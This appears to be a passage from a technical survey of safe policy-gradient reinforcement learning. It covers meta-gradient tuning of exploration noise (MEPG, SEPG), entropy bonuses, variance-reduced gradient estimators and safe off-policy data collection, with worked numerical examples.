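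The constants above are for policies that are linear in fixed features. For a Gaussian policy whose mean comes from a neural network, the same argument would need limits on the network's first and second derivatives over all states and weights. Papini and colleagues suggest that smooth activation functions might provide these limits, but they give no numbers. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that the older methods, conservative policy iteration and its safe variant, also have no version with function approximation that guarantees improvement at each step. Errors in the approximated values can corrupt updates and cause oscillation or divergence even with unlimited data.

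## Choosing the exploration noise with a meta-gradient

Many implementations of policy gradients adjust the exploration noise like any other parameter, by gradient ascent on expected return. They usually adjust $\omega = \log\sigma$, because every value of $\omega$ gives a positive $\sigma$. We now use $\theta$ for the parameters of the mean action alone, so expected return is $J(\theta,\omega)$. In their 2020 paper on adaptive exploration, Papini and colleagues argued that this rule tends to remove the noise too early. They replaced it with a meta-gradient that also accounts for how the noise affects the next update.

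### Why gradient ascent removes the noise

In a one-step task with reward $-a^2$ and a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected return is $-\mu^2-\sigma^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\omega$ is $-2\sigma^2$, which is negative and does not depend on $\mu$. The noise therefore shrinks just as fast when the mean is 100 as when it is 0 and the agent has nothing left to learn.

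Noise allows longer safe steps and steadier gradient estimates, but these benefits appear only in later updates, so $J$ at the current parameters does not reflect them. *Safe Policy Optimization* (Papini, 2020), a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, adds that the standard convergence proof for REINFORCE needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ tends to zero during training, that number grows without limit and the proof no longer guarantees convergence. Montenegro and colleagues kept $\sigma$ fixed in their 2024 analysis for much the same reason.

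The derivative is positive on some tasks. If the mean lies between two good actions, where return is lower, more noise raises expected return and gradient ascent will increase $\sigma$. But it does so only when the extra noise raises expected return immediately.

### What an entropy bonus repairs

The usual remedy is to pay the agent for acting randomly. The entropy of a policy in a state is the average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$ over its actions, and for a one-dimensional Gaussian it equals $\omega$ plus a constant. Papini and colleagues write the modified reward as $(1-\tau)r + \tau H$, where $H$ is the entropy and $\tau$ its weight. In the one-step task, the derivative with respect to $\omega$ becomes

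$$-2(1-\tau)\sigma^2 + \tau,$$

which is zero at $\sigma^2 = \tau/(2(1-\tau))$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the noise settles at about 0.24 instead of vanishing.

However, the noise settles at 0.24 whatever the mean is. An agent with $\mu = 100$ gets the same noise as one with $\mu = 0$, and the second agent keeps losing 0.056 per action to exploration it no longer needs. The level also depends on the units of the reward, since multiplying all rewards by ten cuts $\sigma^2$ to a tenth. The designer therefore has to tune $\tau$ for each task and usually reduce it over time. Reducing it can work well. In the grid with two rewards from *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization*, about 25% of random starting points led plain gradient ascent to a suboptimal policy, even with exact gradients. With an entropy bonus that faded during training, none did.

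In tasks with several steps, a bonus that does not fade can also change which states the agent prefers. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with actions between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to state A, where actions within 0.1 of zero earn 1 and all others earn −20. Any other first action leads to state B, where every action earns −1. The best policy therefore starts with a negative action. With an entropy weight of 1, however, state A is worth about $1 + \ln 0.2 \approx -0.6$, because the agent must keep almost all its actions within a tenth of the range. State B is worth about $-1 + \ln 2 \approx -0.3$, because the agent can act completely at random there without lowering its reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm built on the entropy bonus, learned to go to state B. More data would not have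 helped, since this is the optimal choice under the modified objective.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control problems. SAC did worse than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method, at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At some moments in these tasks, only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. SAC did better on three other tasks, and in one of them the bonus led it round a wall that trapped PPO. When they modified SAC to ignore the bonus in states where it distorted the action values most, it learned to control the vehicle and the quadrotor much better. They do not propose this as a practical algorithm, because identifying those states requires comparing values from across the whole action range in every state.

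### Looking one update ahead

The Meta-Exploring Policy Gradient (MEPG) of Papini and colleagues needs no bonus. It starts from the fact that the safe step size for the mean parameters is proportional to $\sigma^2$, and updates them by

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\sigma^2\, \frac{\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)}{\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)\|}.$$

Dividing by the length of the gradient means that the parameters always move a distance of exactly $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer sets. More noise now buys a longer step, so the agent can ask which noise level would give the best return *after* the step. To first order, the return after a short step is the current return plus the step's length times the slope. This gives the look-ahead objective

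$$\tilde J(\theta,\omega) = J(\theta,\omega) + \alpha\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)\|.$$

Since $\sigma^2 = e^{2\omega}$, its derivative with respect to $\omega$ has three terms:

$$\nabla_\omega \tilde J = \nabla_\omega J \;+\; 2\alpha\sigma^2\|\nabla_\theta J\| \;+\; \alpha\sigma^2\,\nabla_\omega\|\nabla_\theta J\|.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which accounts for the immediate harm or benefit of noise. The second is never negative. It raises the noise, which lengthens the next step, and it is largest where return changes most steeply with the mean parameters. The third changes the noise in whichever direction would make that slope steeper, which can help an agent leave a plateau.

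A task that pays 1 for any action above zero and −1 for any other shows the third term at work. With the mean at −2 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the agent almost never sees a positive reward, and the slope in $\mu$ is about 0.0005. At $\sigma = 2$ it is 0.24. (On this task the plain gradient would raise $\sigma$ too, because a badly placed mean benefits from noise.)

Each round of MEPG then goes as follows:

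1. The agent collects $N$ episodes with the current mean and noise.
2. It estimates $\nabla_\theta J$, $\nabla_\omega J$ and the mixed derivative $\nabla_\omega\|\nabla_\theta J\|$, and combines them into $\nabla_\omega\tilde J$.
3. It changes $\omega$ by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction of the meta-gradient.
4. It moves the mean parameters by $\alpha\sigma^2$ along their own estimated gradient, using the old $\sigma$.

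The mixed derivative takes little extra computation but can make the meta-gradient estimate noisier. With a single $\sigma$, dividing the meta-gradient by its length leaves only its sign, so each update multiplies or divides $\sigma$ by $e^\eta$. At $\eta = 0.01$, each update changes $\sigma$ by about 1%, and halving it takes at least 69 updates.

### A worked example

For the reward $-a^2$, the gradient with respect to the mean is $-2\mu$, whose length $2|\mu|$ does not depend on $\sigma$. The third term is therefore zero, and the other two give

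$$\nabla_\omega\tilde J = -2\sigma^2 + 4\alpha\sigma^2|\mu| = 2\sigma^2\,(2\alpha|\mu| - 1).$$

The noise grows when the mean is more than $1/(2\alpha)$ from the optimum and shrinks when it is closer. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this distance is 5. At $\sigma = 1$, the meta-gradient is 2 for a mean of 10 and −1.2 for a mean of 2, while the ordinary gradient is −2 in both cases.

The example also shows that the first-order approximation ignores overshooting. Computing the return after the step exactly would change the bracket to $2\alpha|\mu| - 2\alpha^2\sigma^2 - 1$. For a mean of 10, that is positive only up to $\sigma \approx 7.1$, where the step takes the mean from 10 to 5. MEPG's version has no such limit, so the meta-gradient would still increase the noise at $\sigma = 15$, even though the next step would carry the mean past the optimum to −12.5.

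The guarantees for safe updates assume bounded rewards, so they don't apply to this reward, which has no lower limit. The example still illustrates the heuristic, but MEPG itself has no guarantee on any task.

### MEPG on Cart-Pole

Papini and colleagues tested MEPG on a version of Cart-Pole with continuous actions and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The maximum return is 1,000, and an agent can easily get stuck on policies that balance the pole but let the cart drift out of bounds. They compared four methods over 100,000 episodes, with ten runs each, starting from a very high noise level ($\sigma = 5$) and a low one ($\sigma = 0.5$).

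A fixed noise level of 5 was too high to reach the best final return, and 0.5 was too low to explore properly. Ordinary gradient ascent on $\omega$ reduced the noise from both starting points. It also diverged at the step size that suited the entropy bonus, so it needed a step size ten times smaller, which slowed learning. The entropy bonus kept the noise from collapsing and allowed the larger step size, but did not do significantly better than fixed noise. MEPG settled on an intermediate noise level from both starting points, learned faster than the other methods and reached the maximum return. However, its return oscillated noticeably while it learned, which an agent with a return floor has to avoid.

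MEPG found a good noise level from both starting points, but only after a grid search tuned its step sizes separately for each. Papini's thesis reports $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$ for the high starting noise level, and $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$ for the low one. The 2020 paper calls the result a proof of concept and still regards entropy bonuses as the natural choice for most applications because they are simple.

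### Changing the noise safely

The Stably Exploring Policy Gradient (SEPG) adds a limit on the loss from each update. This limit is hard to enforce because the smoothness constant for the mean parameters is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so it changes whenever the noise does. A minimum $\sigma$ would restore a single constant, but every step would then have to be short enough for that minimum, and the policy could never become deterministic. SEPG instead alternates between updating the mean with the noise fixed and updating the noise with the mean fixed, and it collects a new batch between the two updates.

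For the mean, SEPG uses the largest safe step for a fixed $\sigma$. For the noise, it needs a smoothness constant with respect to $\omega$, and this turns out not to depend on $\sigma$ at all. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\omega$ is $x^2-1$, where $x = (a-\mu)/\sigma$ has the same standard normal distribution at every noise level. The three smoothing constants are $4/\sqrt{2\pi e}$, 2 and 2, which give

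$$G = \frac{4 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma}{\pi e(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

or about 2,086 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\max} = 1$.

The noise update follows the meta-gradient, which may point in a direction that lowers $J$. SEPG therefore computes the projection of the true gradient on the meta-gradient,

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle \nabla_\omega J,\, \nabla_\omega\tilde J\rangle}{\|\nabla_\omega\tilde J\|},$$

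which is the rate at which expected return changes along the meta-gradient. Moving $\omega$ a distance $d$ in that direction changes expected return by at least $\lambda d - Gd^2/2$. Setting this equal to the requirement $C$ and taking the larger root gives the longest safe move:

$$d_{\max} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 - 2GC}\right).$$

The table shows the result for $G = 2{,}086$ and an ordinary gradient of length 5.

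| Requirement $C$ | Gradients agree ($\lambda = 5$) | Gradients conflict ($\lambda = -5$) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (loss allowed) | 0.0125 | 0.0077 |
| 0 (monotonic improvement) | 0.0048 | 0 |
| 0.003 (gain required) | 0.0041 | −0.0007 |

A step of 0.0077 changes $\sigma$ by 0.8%. When the gradients conflict, an agent that may lose a little return can still take a small step along the meta-gradient. Under monotonic improvement, it has to stay where it is. If it must gain return, it takes a negative step, moving against the meta-gradient to improve $J$. The 2020 paper describes the step as negative whenever the gradients conflict, but under its own formula this is true only when the agent must gain return. Papini's thesis corrects the description.

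With estimated gradients, let $\hat\lambda$ be the estimated projection and $e_\delta/\sqrt N$ the error limit of a gradient estimate, as before. The bounded-worsening theorem covers any $C \le 0$. If the batch is large enough for the relevant estimate to exceed its error limit, then each update satisfies

$$J(\theta_{k+1},\omega_{k+1}) - J(\theta_k,\omega_k) \ge C \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

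If the batch is too small, the agent collects more episodes or stops. The meta-gradient estimate needs no separate error limit because, although a bad estimate may change the noise in an unhelpful direction, the size of the change depends on how it could affect $J$.

The 2020 paper's formula for the estimated case is flawed when the gradients conflict. It subtracts the error limit from $|\hat\lambda|$, which understates how bad the conflict could be. With $\hat\lambda = -5$, an error limit of 2 and $C = -0.1$, it allows a move of 0.0085, for which the bound permits a loss of 0.134. The thesis subtracts the error limit from $\hat\lambda$ itself, which gives −7 and allows a move of 0.0070, keeping the loss within 0.1.

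### What SEPG achieved

Papini and colleagues first tested SEPG on a one-dimensional linear-quadratic task, with $\delta = 0.2$, batches of 500 episodes and an initial $\sigma$ of 1. They compared SEPG under monotonic improvement with the 2013 adaptive step size of Pirotta and colleagues, which has no safe way to change the noise. SEPG lowered the noise and reached higher returns. Another version, with a return floor at the initial policy's expected return, learned faster and reached the optimum within 500,000 episodes.

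Then they returned to Cart-Pole, starting from $\sigma = 5$, with fixed requirements of −10, −100 and −1,000 and five runs for each. SEPG oscillated less than MEPG. It first reduced the noise and later raised it again, which a decreasing schedule cannot do. But it reached the best return in a reasonable time only with the requirement of −1,000.

A safety limit of −1,000 has no effect on a task where return ranges from 0 to 1,000. These runs also ignored estimation error by setting $\delta = 1$, which reduces the theorem's guarantee to success with a probability of at least zero. The Cart-Pole results therefore show that shorter steps reduce oscillation, but provide little evidence about the guarantee. Papini acknowledges this in the thesis and suggests tuning $C$ by hand as an ordinary hyperparameter, without its precise meaning.

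### What the guarantee allows over a whole run

On the linear-quadratic task, the theorem did apply, but to each update separately. With batches of 500, a run of 500,000 episodes has 1,000 updates, so at $\delta = 0.2$ the theorem allows up to 200 expected failures. If each update failed independently with probability 0.2, the chance of a run with no failures would be about $10^{-97}$. The theorem also doesn't limit how much return a failed update may lose.

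To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 updates below 20%, the agent would need $\delta = 0.0002$ for each update. With Chebyshev's inequality, the batch would then have to be 1,000 times larger to keep the same error limit. Sharper inequalities require a much smaller increase.

A fixed negative $C$ also lets return fall gradually. At $C = -10$, a hundred updates that each meet the constraint could take the Cart-Pole agent from a return of 1,000 to 0. The version with a return floor prevents this, but it has trouble recovering once return drops below the floor, because the requirement $C_k$ is then positive and the next update must make up the whole shortfall. Papini and colleagues note that the largest gain their bounds can guarantee is too small to matter in practice, so probably no step would qualify.

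### Later ways of setting the noise

Researchers have proposed many other rules for exploration noise since 2024. None of those below keeps expected return above a floor at every update.

The simplest rules fix the noise schedule in advance. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) sets the noise at iteration $k$ to $\sigma_0/(k+1)^{0.3}$, which halves after about ten iterations and halves again after about a hundred. The schedule comes from a theorem whose assumptions the learned objective may not satisfy, so the paper uses it mainly because it performs well.

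In 2025, Montenegro and colleagues compared two decreasing noise schedules with noise learned by ordinary gradient ascent on $\omega$, using a simulated swimming robot and five runs per method. With the noise switched off after training, the policies trained with the schedules had average returns of 28.9 and 29.2, and those trained with learned noise averaged 49.8. The schedules had apparently reduced the noise while the agent was still at a poor local optimum. Learned noise can evidently work, despite its failure on Cart-Pole. In a second version of the test, which perturbed the policy's parameters once per episode instead of each action, all three methods scored about 61. They also proved that learned noise converges if $\sigma$ stays above a positive minimum, but this result concerns the end of training, and the experiment used a parametrisation with no such minimum.

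Some methods enforce a minimum directly. *SCRIPT* (2026), a method for controlling simulated humanoids, uses a small network to choose $\sigma$ between fixed limits, so that it can neither vanish nor grow without bound. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, tie the minimum to performance:

$$\sigma_{\min} = \sigma_0\,(1-g),$$

where $g$ is the current return as a fraction of a target. An agent at 60% of its target must keep at least 40% of the initial minimum. This kept agents from settling too early on difficult simulated robot tasks. For an agent with a return floor, though, the rule works the wrong way round: when return drops, it forces the policy to act more randomly. Yan and colleagues are also sceptical of meta-gradients. They cite an earlier attempt to tune SAC's entropy weight with one, which brought only a marginal improvement, and point out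 that a meta-gradient can itself get stuck at a local optimum.

SAC usually adjusts the weight of its entropy bonus to keep the average randomness of single actions near a target. A newer variant, from *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sets a target for the total discounted entropy of an episode instead, so the agent can be random in some states and precise in others. This raised average return on a simulated humanoid from 10,829 to 12,542. Zhan and colleagues had to set a much lower entropy target for the humanoid and a walking robot than for the other tasks, because random actions made these robots fall over. Their theory gives an upper bound on return that rises as the entropy target falls, but guaranteeing a return floor would require a lower bound.

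Other rules vary the noise within an episode. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) adds more noise at the time steps where the objective is most sensitive to the action. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical machine a random action may do the most harm at those steps.

In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) took a pretrained robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements and trained it further on seven simulated tasks. They compared three rules for setting the exploration noise, with three runs per rule. They counted a task as lost if its success rate over the last five tests was below half its starting rate. With a learned noise network, the policy lost four to six of the seven tasks in every run. With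 fixed noise, it lost tasks in two of the three runs. With a controller that raised the noise in unfamiliar or difficult situations and cut it elsewhere, it lost none, but its overall success rate still fell from 65% before training to between 56% and 59%. In a single trial run at higher numerical precision, the policy lost three tasks even with the controller.

Two results do place some limit on the return lost to exploration. *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of Continuous-Time Indefinite Linear--Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2025) adapts the policy's variance from data and proves that the total shortfall against the best policy grows more slowly than time. The average shortfall tends to zero, but early episodes can still be poor.

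The other is the proof by Montenegro and colleagues in 2025 that, for Gaussian noise and a fixed mean, changing the noise from $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ changes expected return by at most $\Lambda\sqrt d\,|\sigma_1-\sigma_2|$, where $\Lambda$ and $d$ are as in their bound on the return lost to noise. They used this bound to prove convergence, but it could also serve as a safety rule for noise updates. If $\Lambda\sqrt d$ is 50 and the agent may lose 1 unit of expected return, it can change $\sigma$ by up to 0.02 in either direction. The rule needs no gradient estimate, so it has no sampling error or failure probability. But it requires knowing $\Lambda$, which depends on the environment, whereas SEPG requires only the largest possible reward.

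## Reducing the variance of gradient and meta-gradient estimates

The word "variance" has two meanings in work on exploration noise. The variance of the policy, $\sigma^2$, measures how widely the agent's actions spread around their mean. The variance of a gradient estimate measures how much the estimate varies from one batch of episodes to another. Lowering the policy's variance can raise the estimate's variance, sometimes by a lot.

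Take a one-step task with a Gaussian policy, $a = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and the reward $c + k(a-\mu) + \xi$. Here $\xi$ is luck that has nothing to do with the action, with an average of zero and a variance of $v$. The true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $k$. With a control variate $b$, one episode gives the estimate $(c - b + k\sigma\varepsilon + \xi)\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, which averages $k$ and has variance

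$$\frac{(c-b)^2 + v}{\sigma^2} + 2k^2.$$

The table uses $c = 10$, $k = 1$ and $v = 4$.

| Exploration noise $\sigma$ | Variance with $b = 0$ | Variance with $b = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 418 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 10,402 | 402 |

A policy with small $\sigma$ tries nearly the same action every time. The reward differences used to estimate the gradient shrink with $\sigma$, but the random noise in the reward does not.

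Guaranteeing a return takes more episodes when gradient estimates are noisier. With Chebyshev's inequality, the safe batch size of Papini, Pirotta and Restelli is proportional to $\nu^2$, an upper bound on the variance of a single-episode estimate. For a Gaussian policy, $\nu^2$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so halving $\sigma$ quadruples the batch. It also cuts the safe step size to a quarter, so for a gradient of the same length the guaranteed gain per episode falls to a sixteenth.

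### Control variates and causality

Write $S = \sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ for the direction that makes an episode's actions more likely. Its average is zero, because probabilities always sum to one and raising some must lower others, which is why a constant control variate $b$ causes no bias. The variance of $(R-b)S$ is a quadratic function of $b$, and its minimum is at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}.$$

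In the one-step task $b^* = c$, which is why the last column of the table is so much smaller. No constant can remove the luck term $v/\sigma^2$. A control variate that depends on the state, such as an estimate of $V(s)$, can also remove luck that is already reflected in the state.

The GPOMDP estimator, which Baxter and Bartlett published in 2001, removes another source of noise. REINFORCE multiplies every action's term by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. An action cannot affect those, so they add noise without information. GPOMDP pairs each reward only with the actions up to that point:

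$$\hat g = \sum_{h=0}^{T-1}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{h}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right)\big(\gamma^h r_h - b_h\big).$$

In his thesis, Papini bounds the variance of a single-episode estimate for both methods, without control variates:

$$\text{REINFORCE: } \frac{\xi_2 r_{\max}^2\, T(1-\gamma^T)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \text{GPOMDP: } \frac{\xi_2 r_{\max}^2(1-\gamma^T)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\xi_2 = r_{\max} = 1$, the REINFORCE bound is 10,000 for episodes of 100 steps and 100,000 for episodes of 1,000 steps. The GPOMDP bound is about 1,000 for both lengths. At 10 steps, the GPOMDP bound is looser than the REINFORCE bound (651 against 424), but only because the last line of its proof drops a factor. Keeping that factor lowers the GPOMDP bound to 197.

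Both bounds contain $\xi_2 = M^2/\sigma^2$, so both grow as the policy narrows. Neither changes when the agent adds a good control variate, so an agent that sets its batch size from $\nu^2$ would collect just as many episodes as it would without one. To benefit from the control variate, it has to use the variance it measures. Papini lists as an open problem whether variance-minimising control variates permit tighter bounds. Papini's thesis also includes a version that treats the average gradient as normally distributed, which Papini calls "semi-safe" because the approximation is justified only for large batches.

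### Reusing an earlier gradient

An agent that has just estimated a gradient accurately should not have to start again after a small update. Stochastic variance-reduced policy gradient (SVRPG), which Papini and several colleagues introduced in 2018, builds on this idea. The agent collects a large batch of $N$ episodes with a policy $\tilde\theta$, called the snapshot. For the next few updates it collects only $B$ episodes each time, with $B$ much smaller than $N$, and uses them to estimate how the gradient has changed:

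$$\hat v = \hat g_N(\tilde\theta) + \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[g(\tau_i;\theta) - w(\tau_i)\,g(\tau_i;\tilde\theta)\Big], \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_t\frac{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Here $g(\tau;\theta)$ is the gradient estimate from one episode. The importance weight $w$ corrects for the new episodes coming from the current policy rather than the snapshot. Because both terms in the bracket use the same episodes, most of their noise cancels while the two policies are close. At the snapshot, the bracket is zero and the estimate is as accurate as the large-batch estimate.

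*Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (Xu, Gao and Gu, 2019) proposes a variant called SRVR-PG, which estimates the change in the gradient since the previous update instead of since the snapshot, and adds it to the previous gradient estimate. Consecutive policies are more alike than the current policy and the snapshot, so the importance weights stay closer to 1.

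The usual comparison counts the episodes needed to reach a policy where the squared length of the gradient averages at most $\epsilon$.

| Estimator | Episodes needed | At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, GPOMDP | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| SVRPG | $\epsilon^{-5/3}$ | about 2,200 |
| SRVR-PG | $\epsilon^{-3/2}$ | 1,000 |

The original analysis of SVRPG gave a sample complexity of $\epsilon^{-2}$, no better than that of REINFORCE. Pan Xu and colleagues improved this rate by showing that the variance of the importance weights shrinks with the squared distance between the current policy parameters and the snapshot. These rates do not describe the return during training.

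The proofs for SVRPG and SRVR-PG assume a limit on the variance of the importance weights. This is a strong assumption, since a weight is a product over the whole episode. If the mean action has shifted by $\Delta$ in every state and the noise has not changed, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}[w] = e^{T\Delta^2/\sigma^2} - 1.$$

For a shift of 0.1 over 100 steps, this variance is 1.7 at $\sigma = 1$, 54 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and about $7\times10^{10}$ at $\sigma = 0.2$. Even with the mean fixed, cutting the noise $\sigma$ by 10% after the snapshot gives a variance of about 16 over 100 steps. Cutting it by 30% makes the variance infinite, because the current policy almost never takes some of the actions that the snapshot would have taken. Papini suggests watching for this and taking a new snapshot early.

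Xu and colleagues say their method has an advantage over Hessian-aided policy gradient, which needs $T^2$ times as many episodes. But the Hessian-aided method uses no importance weights, and Papini points out that the bound on these weights can hide a factor that grows exponentially with $T$. The proofs also assume a bound on $\nabla\log\pi$ for every action. A Gaussian policy breaks this assumption because the gradient grows without bound for extreme actions. Restricting the range of actions would restore the bound, but the policy would no longer be Gaussian.

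In practice the gains vary by task. In Papini's thesis, SVRPG with $N = 100$ and $B = 10$ learned a 100-step version of Cart-Pole faster than GPOMDP with batches of 10. On a simulated swimming robot with 500-step episodes, the improvement was slight. Both tests used an adaptive optimiser because the step sizes from the theory were too small to be practical. Xu and colleagues instead tuned fixed settings by grid search, and on three classic control tasks the methods ranked in the order the theory predicts.

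A version of SRVR-PG that randomises the policy's parameters instead of its actions has the same rate and did better on some tasks.

### Why a meta-gradient needs second derivatives

Let $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\nabla J(\theta)$ be the parameters after an update. By the chain rule, the gradient of the return after the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta') = \big(I + \alpha\nabla^2 J(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J(\theta').$$

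The update already contains a first derivative, so differentiating through it produces a second one. (The same applies to meta-gradients that tune Lagrange multipliers.)

For MEPG, the second derivative appears in $\nabla_\omega\|g\|$, where $g = \nabla_\theta J$ and $\omega = \log\sigma$. Differentiating the length of a vector gives $\langle g, \nabla_\omega g\rangle/\|g\|$. Let $S_\theta$ and $S_\omega$ be the derivatives of the episode's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ and $\omega$. Since $g = \mathbb{E}[R\,S_\theta]$, the noise affects $g$ both through the episodes that the agent samples and through $S_\theta$ itself:

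$$\nabla_\omega g = \mathbb{E}[R\,S_\theta S_\omega] + \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\omega S_\theta].$$

For a Gaussian policy $S_\theta$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^2 = e^{-2\omega}$, so the last term is $-2g$. Therefore

$$\nabla_\omega\|g\| = \frac{\langle g,\; \mathbb{E}[R\,S_\theta S_\omega]\rangle}{\|g\|} - 2\|g\|.$$

MEPG multiplies this by $\alpha\sigma^2$ and adds $2\alpha\sigma^2\|g\|$, which cancels the last term:

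$$\nabla_\omega\tilde J = \nabla_\omega J + \alpha\sigma^2\,\frac{\langle g,\; \mathbb{E}[R\,S_\theta S_\omega]\rangle}{\|g\|}.$$

$S_\omega$ is positive for episodes whose actions were unusually far from the mean. The look-ahead part of the meta-gradient therefore raises the noise when those episodes push the mean in the same direction as the average gradient, but more strongly.

Automatic differentiation gives the wrong derivative with respect to $\omega$ when applied to an estimate of $g$ computed from sampled episodes. The software treats the sampled actions as fixed, so it omits the term $\mathbb{E}[R\,S_\theta S_\omega]$ and returns only $-2g$. MEPG's meta-gradient would then reduce to $\nabla_\omega J$, the ordinary gradient that MEPG is meant to replace.

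The correct estimate is noisy because $S_\theta S_\omega$ multiplies two sums over the whole episode. Suppose the return is pure noise, independent of the actions, with variance $v$, and the mean action is a single parameter. Over $T$ steps, one episode's estimate of $g$ has variance $vT/\sigma^2$, but its estimate of the product term has variance $v(2T^2 + 8T)/\sigma^2$. At 100 steps, the second variance is 208 times the first.

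Estimation noise also biases MEPG's update. An estimated gradient is on average longer than the true one, and its length is positive even where the true gradient is zero. The term $2\alpha\sigma^2\|\hat g\|$ therefore increases the policy's exploration noise more than it should. Papini's thesis attributes MEPG's oscillations partly to the variance of the meta-gradient estimate.

### Estimators for meta-gradients

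Most work on these estimators concerns a different use of meta-gradients: finding starting parameters from which one policy gradient step adapts the agent to a new task. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, found that the original implementation of a well-known method for this, MAML, had made the automatic differentiation mistake. They split the second derivative of expected return into three parts:

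- the second derivative of each action's log-probability;
- products of first derivatives at the same time step;
- cross terms, which capture how changing the policy alters the value of an action through later steps.

| Estimator | Parts it includes | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Naive differentiation | Second derivatives of log-probabilities only | Large |
| DiCE | All three | None |
| Low-variance curvature | All except the cross terms | Some, negligible near a local optimum under certain conditions |

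DiCE multiplies each reward by a product of ratios $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\bot\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, where $\bot$ marks what follows as a constant for differentiation. Each ratio equals 1, so the reward's value is unchanged, but the product's derivatives account for how the policy affects the sampled episodes. The low-variance curvature estimator uses one ratio at a time instead of a product.

Rothfuss and colleagues compared the estimators on six simulated walking and running tasks, with at least three runs each. Policies learned fastest with the low-variance estimator throughout, and slowly with DiCE. On the three tasks where they measured meta-gradient noise, DiCE's relative standard deviation was 60% higher on average. That is about 2.6 times the variance, so DiCE would need about 2.6 times as many episodes to match the low-variance estimator. However, the low-variance estimator's bias made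 it unstable on one task with a plain optimiser. The full ProMP algorithm, which limits how far the policy can move, appeared to fix this.

In another of their tests, an agent had to explore to find which of four corners held the reward, and it received nothing until it was close to that corner. The agent never learned to search with the naive estimator and failed the task, but with the low-variance estimator it learned to visit all four corners before adapting.

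In the pure-luck example, dropping the cross terms would reduce the variance of MEPG's product term from 208 to 10 times that of $g$. But the dropped terms include the effect of noise at one step on the value of actions at another, which could matter when every step shares the same $\sigma$. The ProMP experiments tuned starting parameters, so they do not show whether dropping these terms is worthwhile when tuning exploration noise.

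A control variate can reduce the noise without dropping any terms. In *MAME*, Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019) trained a separate policy only to gather informative data for the next update. Plain DiCE gradients made its training unstable, so they rewrote the meta-gradient as an ordinary policy gradient whose "reward" at each step is that observation's contribution to the improvement after the update. The agent can then learn a value function $V$ for this reward and use the advantage $r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$. Subtracting $V_t$ causes no bias, but replacing the later rewards with a learned $V_{t+1}$ does if the value function is inaccurate. They report that the whole method matched or beat earlier ones on standard tasks, but that comparison also reflects the separate policy and a different kind of inner update.

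### Choosing the policy that gathers the data

An agent can learn about one policy from data collected with another. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) looks for the data-collection policy that minimizes the variance of the estimate of a target policy's return, subject to a limit on expected cost.

Suppose the target policy chooses equally between action A, with reward 9 and cost 3, and action B, with reward 1 and cost 1. Its expected reward is 5, its expected cost is 2 and the variance of a single sample is 16. Choosing A 90% of the time and reweighting the rewards would give exactly 5 every time, with zero variance, but would raise the expected cost to 2.8. If the agent may exceed the target's cost by 20%, it can choose A 70% of the time, which leaves a variance of 4.8. If it may not exceed the target's cost, it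 has to keep the target policy.

For longer tasks, their algorithm works backwards from the last step and solves a small convex problem in each state. The exact solution is unbiased, meets the cost limit, and never has more variance than running the target policy. In practice the agent has to learn the required quantities from logged data, and errors in these estimates can weaken the guarantees.

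Chen and colleagues tested their method under the strictest limit, which allowed no extra cost. On grid tasks, its average cost per episode was about 15% below that of the target policy, while an earlier method that minimised variance without a limit had a cost about 60% above it. On five simulated robot tasks, their method reached a given accuracy with 25% to 57% less total cost than running the target policy.

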